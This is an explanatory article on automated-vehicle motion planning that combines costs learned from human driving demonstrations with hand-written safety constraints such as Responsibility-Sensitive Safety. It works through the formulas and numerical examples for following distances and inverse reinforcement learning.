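# Learned driving style under rule-based safety constraints

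## How a planner divides work between learned preferences and fixed rules

Some automated vehicles run on driving software with two parts. Engineers train one part on recordings of human driving, and it ranks the available manoeuvres by how closely they resemble what a competent driver would do. They write the other part, the rule layer, by hand as a list of checks that determine which manoeuvres the vehicle may carry out. The learned part determines driving style, including how much room the car leaves to the one ahead, how hard it brakes for a queue and how soon it pulls away afterwards. The rule layer covers matters that few engineers would leave to imitation, such as collisions, red lights and the edge of the road.

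Learned preferences and fixed rules are both part of the motion planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, yield or change lane) and trajectory planning (the exact motion, moment by moment). Learned preferences and fixed rules interact mainly in trajectory planning.

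### What goes in and what comes out

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington et al., 2022) describes a planner with fairly typical inputs. The planner receives the car's own speed, acceleration and steering, and the type, position, size and speed of the road users around it. It also receives the route, about a second of recent history, and a detailed map with lanes, road boundaries, traffic lights and speed limits. Other software has already turned the camera images into a list of objects, so the planner does not receive the images themselves.

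The planner outputs a trajectory, a planned sequence of positions, headings and speeds at fixed time steps. A lower-level controller turns it into steering, throttle and braking. The planner then starts again with new sensor data, many times per second in the trucks from the developer Aurora that Bagnell (2024) describes in *AI Alignment*. The vehicle therefore usually follows only the start of each trajectory before receiving a new one, so a slight bias in how the planner chooses trajectories recurs every cycle and becomes a driving habit.

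### Costs and constraints

At any moment the vehicle could follow many trajectories. A cost function gives each one a single number, and lower is better. A hand-made cost is often a weighted sum of penalties for harsh braking, drifting from the lane centre and losing time. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, usually work with rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) use this equivalence in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* to extend their criticism of rewards to costs.

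Putting everything on one scale has a consequence that is easy to miss: enough gain on one term will pay for a loss on any other. Suppose a designer awards 1 point for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −9 for a crash. Let p be the chance of arriving safely. Driving and staying parked score equally when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−9) = 0,

which gives p = 0.9. Software that maximises the expected score will set out whenever it crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. The designer may never have considered that number, but the three scores imply it.

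Knox and colleagues did this kind of calculation for nine published reward functions for automated driving. Seven of them gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. Even under the most cautious of the nine, software would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. Researchers had written these functions by hand, one of them for a racing game. A cost function learned from good drivers may well strike a better balance, but it still combines safety and comfort into one score, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other.

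A trajectory either meets a constraint or fails it, and, unlike with a cost, doing better elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of safety methods for robots and vehicles, treats safety as a constraint: minimise a performance cost, subject to a safety condition. Some planners imitate a constraint with a very large penalty, but a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh any finite penalty, so only an infinite one is equivalent to a constraint.

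*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes methods that treat safety as a learned preference from those that enforce it as a fixed rule. With "soft constraints", the software weighs safety as part of its objective and usually becomes safer with training, but its safety can't be guaranteed. Hard guarantees require a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which a checker uses to verify each action before the vehicle takes it.

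A planner that combines a learned cost with hard constraints has this general form:

τ* = arg min c_θ(τ, x), over all τ in S(x)

- x is the situation, meaning everything the planner receives.
- τ (tau) is one candidate trajectory.
- c_θ is the learned style cost. It assigns a low number to a trajectory that resembles human driving in situation x.
- θ (theta) stands for the adjustable numbers inside that function. Training sets them from demonstrations, which are recorded stretches of human driving.
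- S(x) is the admissible set, the trajectories that the rule layer allows in situation x.
- "arg min" picks out the trajectory with the lowest cost, and τ* is that trajectory, the one the vehicle sets out to drive.

*Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* (2020) describes a planner with nearly this structure. The planner generates a finite set of trajectories and selects the one with the best weighted score. Training adjusts the weights until the selected trajectory is close to what a human driver did from the same starting point.

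S(x) is harder to define than the notation suggests. Hsu and colleagues point out that a drone which has hit nothing is still unsafe if it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Similarly, a rule that forbade only contact would allow trajectories that make a later crash unavoidable, so a useful rule must also cover what the car can do afterwards. Rules can also be too strict. A parked car meets every collision rule but makes no progress, and Hsu and colleagues describe early prototypes that could not find a safe enough merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. S(x) can also be empty, for instance when another driver cuts in at close range. The formula then has no solution, so the engineers must have provided a fallback, usually hard braking.

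### Why engineers split the work

Writing a planner's whole cost function by hand takes a lot of work. Phan-Minh and colleagues call the tuning "painstaking", because an improvement in one kind of situation often makes another worse. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) adds that engineers must invent new terms or re-tune old ones for each scenario, which scales poorly to new places. The resulting planner also tends not to drive like a person, because the human trade-off between comfort, safety and progress is very hard to write down. *SafetyNet* argues that hard constraints, such as avoiding obstacles, take far less engineering. This difference seems to be the main reason engineers write those constraints by hand and have the planner learn the trade-off.

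There is some evidence that learning driving preferences works better than coding them by hand. In *Watch This* (2016), a cost function learned from demonstrations significantly outperformed the carefully handcrafted one then running on the team's own research vehicles. It also kept working when a sensor was miscalibrated, while the handcrafted one failed badly. The comparison uses one team's baseline from a decade ago, so it is better evidence that learning helps than of how much it helps.

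Learned planners have the opposite weakness. Nobody can guarantee what they will do, and their training data contain few of the situations that matter most. Bagnell's examples are wrong-way traffic on an interstate and drivers who run red lights. Demonstrations of these may not exist, or may show an expert making a mistake in an unfamiliar situation. Vitelli and colleagues also found that collisions in simulation fell only slowly as they enlarged the training set.

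According to *RAD-LAD* (2026), planners that rely purely on imitation still often adhere poorly to safety constraints in closed-loop tests, where the planner's own choices determine the situations it meets next. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that adding a rule-based component substantially raises learned planners' scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. These hybrids are currently the most effective class of planner on that benchmark.

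Companies describe similar divisions. Aurora makes stopping at red lights an "invariant", a property that must always hold, and its system learns from expert drivers how to behave where no invariant applies. Torc, another truck developer, pairs a learned driving stack with redundant rule-based guardrails. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that even the best AI models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, since some rivals are pursuing a single learned system. Waymo's own design also doesn't divide neatly into learned style and fixed rules. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, but the company says that layer is AI-based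 too.

The learned part can also be the constraints rather than the cost, so that human habits shape the planner's limits. Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, learned constraints from human trajectories and reported collisions and road departures below 1% when a conventional planner used them.

### Three ways of joining the parts

Engineers can run safety checks on candidate trajectories first, so that the learned cost ranks only those that pass, as in the DriveIRL planner of Phan-Minh and colleagues. They can let the learned planner finish its plan and replace it if it fails a check, as Vitelli and colleagues do in SafetyNet. Or they can correct a single action, such as a braking command, by changing it just enough to make it permissible. Krasowski and colleagues call the corresponding methods for actions masking, replacement and projection.

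Screening follows the general formula most closely, because the planner uses the learned cost to make the final choice. When the planner replaces or corrects a plan instead, it uses some other criterion, often closeness to the rejected plan. The permitted plan closest to the rejected one may not be the one a human driver would have chosen.

### A car following at 20 m/s

In this example, two cars travel along a straight road at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car is automated, and its learned style cost is lowest at a gap of 24 m, which is a time headway (gap divided by speed) of 24 / 20 = 1.2 s. For illustration, the cost of holding a steady gap of g metres is (g − 24)², and the rule layer contains one rule, a minimum gap of d metres. One source for such a minimum is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas published by the company Mobileye.

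In general, the car settles at the preferred gap or the minimum gap d, whichever is larger. If d is 20 m, the preferred gap of 24 m is allowed and the rule changes nothing. If d is 30 m, the most preferred gap that the rule allows is 30 m, so the car has to drop back by 6 m, for example by driving at 19 m/s for six seconds. It then holds a headway of 1.5 s. The table also includes a version trained on more impatient drivers, with a preferred gap of 12 m.

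| Learned preference | Rule's minimum | Gap the car holds | Time headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 20 m | 24 m | 1.2 s |
| 24 m | 30 m | 30 m | 1.5 s |
| 12 m | 20 m | 20 m | 1.0 s |
| 12 m | 30 m | 30 m | 1.5 s |

*Containment* is the claim that the executed driving stays within the rules whatever the learned part has learned. Formally, τ* lies in S(x) for every θ, provided that S(x) is not empty. One can test this by training the cost on bad drivers and checking the executed trajectories, where a single rule violation counts against the claim. Containment is true almost by definition in the formula, since the lowest-cost member of a set belongs to the set, but in a vehicle it depends on whether the checks use correct inputs and an adequate model of what other road users may do. Hsu and colleagues accordingly describe safety guarantees as conditions under which a system will avoid a specified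 class of failures, rather than as promises of absolute safety.

Containment also leaves behavior inside the boundary unchanged. The same review states that, under its assumptions, an ideal filter exists that passes every permitted action unaltered. For example, a rule requiring a following distance of at least 20 m would not correct a planner that follows at 24 m, even if a careful driver would leave more space.

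*Relocation* is the claim that the outcomes that matter, such as collisions, following distances and delays, now depend on how the rules were written. If it holds, the rule layer is now where misspecification occurs, meaning a mismatch between a written cost or rule and what its designers wanted. The claim can be tested by varying the rules while holding the learned cost fixed, and then doing the reverse. The two learned preferences in the table produce the same gap with a 30 m minimum, so the rule alone determines the outcome, but with a 20 m minimum the choice of demonstrators still makes a difference of 4 m. Relocation is therefore a matter of degree and depends heavily on how often the rule layer changes what the learned part would have done.

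Both claims can be true at once. A rule layer could keep every car at least 20 m from the one ahead, as containment requires, on a wet road where 20 m is too short.

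## How driving style is learned from human demonstrations

A log of human driving records positions and speeds, but not how much the driver minded a hard stop or what distance felt too close, so engineers have to infer a style cost from what the driver did. They usually use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software searches for a cost function under which the recorded driving would have been a good choice. Much of the literature uses a score, or reward, instead of a cost, so the best trajectory has the highest score.

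### From recordings to a score

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) apply the maximum-entropy method, a widely used variant of inverse reinforcement learning, to highway traffic. They assume that a driver imagines several manoeuvres, considers how each would turn out, and usually picks one of the better ones. To imitate this, their software takes five-second clips of traffic on US Highway 101 and generates about 30 smooth trajectories for each clip from the driver's real starting point. The trajectories stay in the lane or move one lane over, and end within 5 m/s of their starting speed.

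The software then reduces every trajectory to a few numbers, its features. Common ones are:

- jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt;
- lateral acceleration, the sideways push in a bend or a lane change;
- the gap to the vehicle ahead, in metres or as a time headway;
- speed, often relative to the limit or to some preferred speed.

Huang and colleagues convert the headway h, in seconds, into a risk feature, e^(−h), which equals 1 when there is no gap and 0.30 at 1.2 s. They also include a feature for how hard the manoeuvre would make other drivers brake.

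The score of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum of its features:

r(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + …

Training has to find the weights θ. A negative weight on jerk, for example, lowers the score of a jerky trajectory. The method turns scores into probabilities with

P(τ) = exp r(τ) / Σ exp r(τ′),

where the sum runs over all candidates τ′ in the same situation. One extra point of score makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. Drivers in this model mostly choose well, but an occasional poor choice does not contradict it. The name "maximum entropy" comes from a property of the formula: of all probability distributions with the same average features, this one spreads the probability most evenly, so it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

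The best weights are those that make the recorded choices most probable. For one recorded trajectory τ_d, the logarithm of its probability is r(τ_d) − log Σ exp r(τ′). Differentiating with respect to one weight θ_k gives

∂ log P(τ_d) / ∂θ_k = f_k(τ_d) − Σ P(τ′) f_k(τ′).

The algorithm adjusts each weight according to the observed feature minus the expected feature, which is the average over all candidates under the current weights. If drivers brake more gently than the current weights predict, the difference for braking is negative and the algorithm lowers that weight, so candidates with hard braking score lower. It repeats this over all the demonstrations until the differences are close to zero. Huang and colleagues also subtract a small penalty for large weights, which keeps the score from overfitting a small sample.

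### Three candidate headways

Suppose a car at 20 m/s can follow the car ahead at a headway h of 0.8, 1.4 or 2.2 s. Each candidate has two features, the risk e^(−h) and the headway h, which stands for whatever drivers dislike about hanging back, such as other cars cutting in. The table shows invented choices by 100 patient and 100 hurried drivers, with the scores that training would fit to each group. Only differences between scores matter, so the table sets the score for 1.4 s to zero.

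| Headway | Gap | Risk feature | Patient drivers | Their fitted score | Hurried drivers | Their fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 16 m | 0.449 | 20 | −1.10 | 70 | +1.16 |
| 1.4 s | 28 m | 0.247 | 60 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| 2.2 s | 44 m | 0.111 | 20 | −1.10 | 8 | −1.01 |

Training can start with both weights at zero, which gives every candidate a probability of one third. The expected risk is then 0.269 and the expected headway 1.47 s. The patient drivers average 0.260 and 1.44 s. Both are slightly below expectation, so both weights become negative, and training ends at

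r(h) = −19.1 e^(−h) − 4.6 h.

The hurried drivers average a risk of 0.378 and a headway of 1.04 s. Their risk is well above expectation, so its weight rises instead, and the fitted score is

r(h) = +4.0 e^(−h) − 0.6 h.

The weight on risk has changed sign. The hurried drivers probably don't enjoy danger. They may be late, or used to traffic where other cars immediately fill a longer gap, and the fitted weights would be the same in either case.

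The patient drivers' score peaks at a headway of ln(19.1/4.6), or about 1.42 s. The hurried drivers' score keeps rising as the gap closes, so a planner that used it would pick 0.4 s over 0.8 s if 0.4 s were also a candidate. A planner also normally takes the highest-scoring candidate every time, rather than sampling one according to the probabilities. From the original candidates, it would therefore always choose 0.8 s, although 30 of the 100 hurried drivers left more room.

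### From matched averages to neural networks

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng proposed finding a reward whose best behaviour has the same average features as the expert's. Many different behaviours can meet this condition, so in 2008 Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey added the maximum-entropy model to choose among them.

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used the method in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015) to learn the styles of individual drivers. A car can follow infinitely many trajectories, so they could not compute the expected features exactly and instead estimated them from one smooth curve optimised under the current weights. Huang and colleagues object that a single best curve cannot represent human driving, which is often suboptimal and often leaves several good options open, and that repeated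 optimisation is slow. Sampling 30 candidates avoids both problems, but the score then covers only the manoeuvres in the sample.

*Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* raises the more basic objection that matching the average features does not guarantee matching the trajectories. If half the drivers follow at 0.8 s and half at 2.2 s, a car that always follows at 1.5 s matches the average but does not drive like any of them. The paper therefore fits its weights to the trajectories themselves rather than to averages.

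A neural network can replace the weighted sum. *Watch This* uses a network to convert laser-scanner measurements into a map of costs. The training signal is still the difference between observed and expected values, but the values are visits to each square of the map instead of hand-picked features. The training data came from 13 people driving more than 120 km on walkways and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes. The DriveIRL planner of Phan-Minh and colleagues also scores trajectories with a network. A network can learn patterns that engineers didn't think to list, but nobody can read a driver's preferences from its parameters, so Huang and colleagues kept the weighted sum.

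Huang and colleagues used 100 vehicles to test how closely such a score predicts a driver's behavior, comparing predicted and true positions at the end of each five-second clip. With a score fitted to each driver, the closest of the three most probable trajectories ended 2.07 m from the true position on average. A single score for all drivers gave 2.68 m, and a hand-written model of car following and lane changing gave 4.50 m. The hand-written model produced only one trajectory per clip, so that comparison favors the learned scores. The comparison between the two learned scores is fairer, and it suggests that one style for a whole fleet will fit most individuals somewhat badly.

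### Learned costs in recent planners

The 2008 method is still in use. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, applied it to small single-seat vehicles that travel in pairs along office corridors so that their passengers can talk. Ten pairs of people drove for 409 minutes in total. The cost function adds up weighted deviations from preferred values, such as speed and the distance between the vehicles. Hard rules apply whatever the weights, so the vehicle stops if no candidate leaves enough room to brake.

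The fitted weights gave the drivers' actual choices a geometric mean probability of 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for equal weights and 0.8% by chance (calculated from the log-likelihoods in the paper). Most of the improvement over chance therefore came from the features and their preferred values rather than from learning the weights. Much of a learned cost function like this one is still engineered. Morales and Ferreri changed several weights by hand after the fit, because fitting to single instants misses faults that build up over a run, such as a vehicle spinning in place. They also drew a quarter of the training samples from slow driving, since otherwise the fit would not have penalized standing still.

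Their recordings also show that fitted preferences can reflect the driving conditions rather than what drivers like. A speed governor capped the vehicles at 1.24 m/s, so the recorded speeds cluster there, which can look like a preference for that speed. Preferred speeds fitted to the recorded medians were even lower, at 1.09 m/s on straights, so the researchers used the cap instead. The pairs also alternated between riding close together on a diagonal and riding wide apart, with typical sideways separations of 0.65 m and 1.41 m. The cost function allows only one preferred distance, and in simulation the vehicles settled at about 1.16 m, the same averaging as in the 1.5 s example.

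Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, learn costs for a full-sized car in a different way, called query-based cost learning. A sampler generates 512 trajectories that the car could physically follow. A neural network assigns each one a cost between 0 and 100 for every moment, under six predictions of how the surrounding traffic may move. During the first second the planner counts the worst of the six costs, and after that their probability-weighted average. Training uses a ranking instead of a likelihood:

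C(candidate) ≥ C(human) + margin.

The margin grows with the candidate's distance from the human trajectory and increases sharply if the candidate hits something or leaves the road. At run time the planner sorts the candidates into 16 groups of similar manoeuvres, blends the low-cost ones within each group, and follows the best blend. An outside signal, such as a red light reported by radio, can push a candidate's cost up to 100. The blend still gives such a candidate a tiny weight, so the signal acts as a very large penalty, not a hard constraint.

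Some recent models learn style from a planner instead of from people. *StyleVLA* (2026) trains a driving model on comfortable, sporty and safe trajectories generated by a conventional planner. Researchers designed and tuned the planner's weights for each style by hand, so the resulting styles reflect their idea of comfortable, sporty and safe driving.

### Comfort and accepted danger

Gap, speed and braking affect both style and safety, so the learned cost can't contain only style and leave all the danger to the rule layer. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 100 m to stop if it slows at 2 m/s², and 50 m at 4 m/s². A weight that penalizes hard braking is a comfort preference, but it also determines how early the car has to react and how much of its gap it will use up before it brakes harder. A long following gap is safer, and many passengers also find it more relaxing.

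Giving the features separate names does not make their weights much easier to interpret. In the three-headway example, risk and headway have a correlation of −0.98 across the candidates. If two of the 100 hurried drivers had chosen 2.2 s instead of 1.4 s, the fitted weights would be +7.3 on risk and +0.4 on headway, instead of +4.0 and −0.6. The predicted choices would barely differ, but an engineer who read the weights as "how much these drivers like danger" would reach a very different conclusion. The data do establish the balance between risk and headway. With a score of the form −a e^(−h) − b h, a car prefers a headway of 1.2 s (24 m at 20 m/s) when a/b is about 3.3. This ratio is the weight on danger relative to convenience, and it depends on how the recorded drivers drove.

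Demonstrations also provide very little information about the eventual consequences of the danger drivers accept, because they contain almost no crashes. Huang and colleagues set the weight on collisions to −10 by hand, after finding that this modelled drivers more accurately than a learned weight.

The best measure of the entanglement comes from Abouelazm and colleagues, who trained versions of their cost function that differed only in the margin and counted how often the planned trajectories collided.

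| What the margin depends on | Collisions, nuScenes recordings | Collisions, German road logs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human trajectory | 0.20% | 1.71% |
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.11% | 1.48% |
| Both | 0.07% | 0.68% |

Resembling human driving was not enough to make the plans safe. But adding resemblance to the explicit safety terms reduced collisions further, by more than half on the German logs, so the human trajectories evidently contained additional safety information. The test compared the plans with recordings, and the car never drove the plans, so the percentages are not crash rates.

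Some features mostly reflect comfort. Jerk on an empty, straight road at low speed has little to do with danger, so engineers could reasonably learn jerk preferences under those conditions and reuse them elsewhere. They can't separate comfort from safety this way for following distance, because it always involves another vehicle.

### Several costs for the same demonstrations

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning "inherently ill-posed" because several rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. If every demonstrator drove at 20 m/s and kept a gap of 24 m, a reward that peaks at a gap of 24 m would fit the demonstrations perfectly, and so would one that peaks at a gap of 1.2 s. At 30 m/s, the distance-based reward would still peak at 24 m, which is now only 0.8 s, while the time-based one would peak at 36 m.

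A constraint can expose the same kind of ambiguity without any change of speed. Suppose the car can keep following at 24 m, drop back to 30 m or change lane, and cost functions A and B assign these options the following costs.

| Option | Cost A | Cost B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow at 24 m | 0 | 0 |
| Drop back to 30 m | 1 | 2 |
| Change lane | 4 | 1 |

Both functions explain drivers who always follow at 24 m. If the rule layer requires at least 30 m, the car drops back under A and changes lane under B. The demonstrations don't show which of these the drivers would choose, because they could always follow at 24 m.

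When drivers vary, the maximum-entropy model narrows the range of scores that fit the demonstrations. In the three-headway example, each option was picked by some drivers, so the shares determined all the score differences. In real data, few or no drivers pick many of the options, and the ranking among those options depends on a few clips, the choice of features and the penalty for large weights. When a rule removes the most popular option, the planner has to rely on that part of the ranking.

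More recordings of the same kind would not fully solve this. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) points out that even perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour leaves a set of possible rewards, including under the maximum-entropy model, and that these can lead to different behaviour in a new environment or under an added constraint. Lazzati and Metelli say most existing methods use whichever reward the training produced, which works if that reward happens to be the right one but has often generalised poorly in experiments. A worst-case method instead minimises the largest possible loss. In the table, dropping back loses at most 1 compared with the better remaining option (if B is right), while changing lane could lose 3 (if A is right), so the car should drop back. This method can be too cautious and is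 hard to compute for realistic problems. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over the possible rewards, which also favours dropping back if A and B are equally likely, but they have tested their version only in numerical simulations.

Demonstrations recorded just after another car cuts into a driver's usual gap would distinguish A from B more directly, because the driver then has to choose between braking, dropping back gradually and changing lane.

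## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and its distance formulas

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) provides a formula for the minimum gap d in the car-following example. Its inventors at Mobileye wanted an alternative to demonstrating safety by mileage. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a planner causes no more than one fatality per billion hours, and any change to the planning code would mean starting again. They instead turned five common-sense rules into mathematics:

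- Don't run into the car ahead.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way when somebody else fails to yield.
- Take care where you can't see.
- Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

### The gap to the car ahead

For the first rule, RSS considers a particular bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes very hard. The car behind takes a moment to react and happens to be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes too, but less hard. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops short of the front one. The formula uses these quantities:

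- v and v_f are the current speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is its strongest acceleration during that time.
- b_min is the deceleration that the rear car is certain to reach once it brakes.
- b_max is the hardest braking that it has to expect from the front car.

During the response time the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and speeds up to v + aρ. Braking from that speed takes another (v + aρ)²/(2b_min). The front car covers v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference, so the minimum safe distance is

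d_min = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)).

The "max" covers the case where the front car is so much faster that the difference is negative.

The formula compares only the cars' stopping points, which is enough as long as b_min is smaller than b_max. The gap may grow at first, but once the speeds are equal it can only shrink until both cars have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end. If the rear car braked harder than the front one, the cars could collide before stopping. For example, a rear car at 30 m/s with b_min = 8 m/s² needs 95 m to stop, including one second of response time at a = 2 m/s². A front car at 20 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 100 m. The formula would give a minimum gap of zero, although the rear car is initially approaching the front car at 10 m/s.

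Now take the running example, with both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s²:

d_min = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

That is a time headway of 2.8 s, more than twice the learned preference of 1.2 s (24 m), so the rule overrides the preference. In the bad case described above, a car following at 24 m would hit the front car at about 16 m/s (58 km/h), when the latter had almost stopped.

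Of the 56.5 m minimum, 20 m comes from the response time, 25 m from the possibility that the front car brakes twice as hard, and 11.5 m from acceleration during the response time. Without the last two assumptions, the minimum would be 20 m and the learned 24 m would pass. Whether this human habit passes therefore depends heavily on the parameters. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) quotes a response time of 0.3 s from a calibration study, and with that value the minimum falls to 34.1 m.

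When two cars drive towards each other, the distances they need to stop add up. At 20 m/s, and with the same values for both, each car needs 81.5 m, which makes 163 m in total.

### Lateral distance

For cars side by side, RSS assumes that both accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until their lateral speed is zero. Let car 1 be on the left, with lateral speeds v₁ and v₂ counted as positive to the right. After the response time the speeds are u₁ = v₁ + ρa_lat and u₂ = v₂ − ρa_lat, where a_lat is the lateral acceleration. With lateral braking b_lat, the minimum distance is

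d_lat = μ + max(0, (v₁ + u₁)ρ/2 + u₁²/(2b_lat) − (v₂ + u₂)ρ/2 + u₂²/(2b_lat)).

The first two terms inside the brackets are how far car 1 could move to the right, and the other two are how far car 2 could move to the left. The margin μ (mu) is there because no car holds its line exactly.

If ρ = 1 s, a_lat = 0.2 m/s², b_lat = 0.8 m/s² and μ = 0.2 m, two cars driving straight ahead need 0.45 m between them. They need 1.23 m if one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s.

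### Dangerous situations and the proper response

A situation is dangerous when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. A car alongside in the next lane is too close longitudinally but not laterally, so it poses no danger until one of the cars moves over. The required reaction, called the *proper response* in RSS, depends on which distance became too short last.

If the longitudinal distance was the last to become too short, the rear car may do anything during its response time except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not set off. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. If the lateral distance was the last to become too short, both cars must stop moving towards each other.

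Suppose an engineer switches on the RSS layer while our car is following 24 m behind another, both at 20 m/s, and the car ahead holds its speed. Our car keeps its speed for the one-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s². After 1.25 s of braking it has slowed to 15 m/s and the gap has grown to 27.1 m, which is exactly the safe distance at that speed. The gap has grown by only 3 m, but it is now sufficient mainly because the formula requires much less distance for a slower car.

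In a cut-in, by contrast, the driver cutting in has the duty to respond. If another driver moves into our lane 24 m ahead at the same speed, the longitudinal distance is already too short and the lateral distance becomes too short last, so that driver must stop moving sideways. Without the fifth rule, our car would have no duty to brake. That rule requires our car to brake or steer out of the way if the other driver keeps coming, provided it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else.

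### From a formula to a layer

RSS can work as a separate layer because the software can check each nearby vehicle separately. Each check sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the lowest limit applies. If the check on the vehicle ahead requires braking at 4 m/s² and all the others permit acceleration at 2 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions to allow this. If they had also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approaches fast from behind, it might have had to accelerate and brake at the same time.

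Any driving policy, whether a learned style cost, a hand-written one or a human driver, may choose freely below the limit, because the formulas use only positions, speeds and accelerations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intended the limits for extreme cases and hoped a comfortable policy would rarely reach them. In the running example, the learned policy would reach its limit all the time, because it prefers less than half the minimum gap.

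Hasuo describes the simplex architecture, a common way to build the layer. A complex controller drives for comfort and progress, and a simple one carries out proper responses. A decision module gives control to the simple controller when the RSS condition is about to fail, and returns it when the gap is safe again. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

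Ride comfort still depends on the learned planner. Hasuo warns that proper responses can be quite harsh. A planner that did not account for the minimum following distance of 56.5 m would probably close in until the simple controller braked, drop back, and then close in again. A planner that chose only among admissible trajectories could settle just above that distance.

### What the proof guarantees

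Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car will never hit the car in front if it starts at a safe distance and makes the proper response whenever the situation becomes dangerous. This holds as long as the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. The proof is by induction over time. Before any crash, the situation must first become dangerous, and at that moment the gap is still d_min, which is just enough for the proper response. The rear car therefore either gets back to a safe distance or stops without touching the front car. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous moment.

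"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proves that no collisions happen on a road with several parallel lanes if every car complies with the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It then extends this result to intersections and hidden areas.

Avoiding a crash depends on the starting condition as well as the response. In the example where the layer was switched on at 24 m, our car responded properly but would still have crashed if the front car had braked hard in the meantime. Three other assumptions also matter.

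If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum, b_max, of 8 m/s², a car following at exactly 56.5 m is 5 m short and can hit it at about 6 m/s. Engineers could increase the safety margin by raising b_max. With an infinite b_max, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary and requires 81.5 m in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow under such a rule. They want regulators to set the parameters.

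The proof assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. Wang's doctoral thesis, *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles*, builds on RSS and lists what this requires a working planner to assume: the sensors cover the full circle around the car and detect every object in view, a detailed map contains all the traffic rules, the car knows its own position almost exactly, and it follows its planned trajectory with negligible error.

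The rear car must be able to brake at b_min on the current road surface. If it can brake at only 3 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance rises from 56.5 m to 76.7 m. RSS permits different values for wet or icy roads, but the software has to identify the road as icy to apply the right ones.

### Causing a crash and being in one

The guarantee is that the car will not *cause* a crash, which is weaker than a guarantee that it won't be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy highway with other cars on all sides. If another car steers into it, it may have no way to avoid a crash, and the only sure way to avoid that situation is to stay off the road.

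Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) holds a road user responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response. This definition is based on the legal idea of a duty of care, meaning the reasonable care that people owe to anyone they might harm. It has some uncomfortable consequences. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light beside a crossing, and a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will wait. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, and the car hits them, the car has complied with RSS and is not responsible, even if the pedestrian dies.

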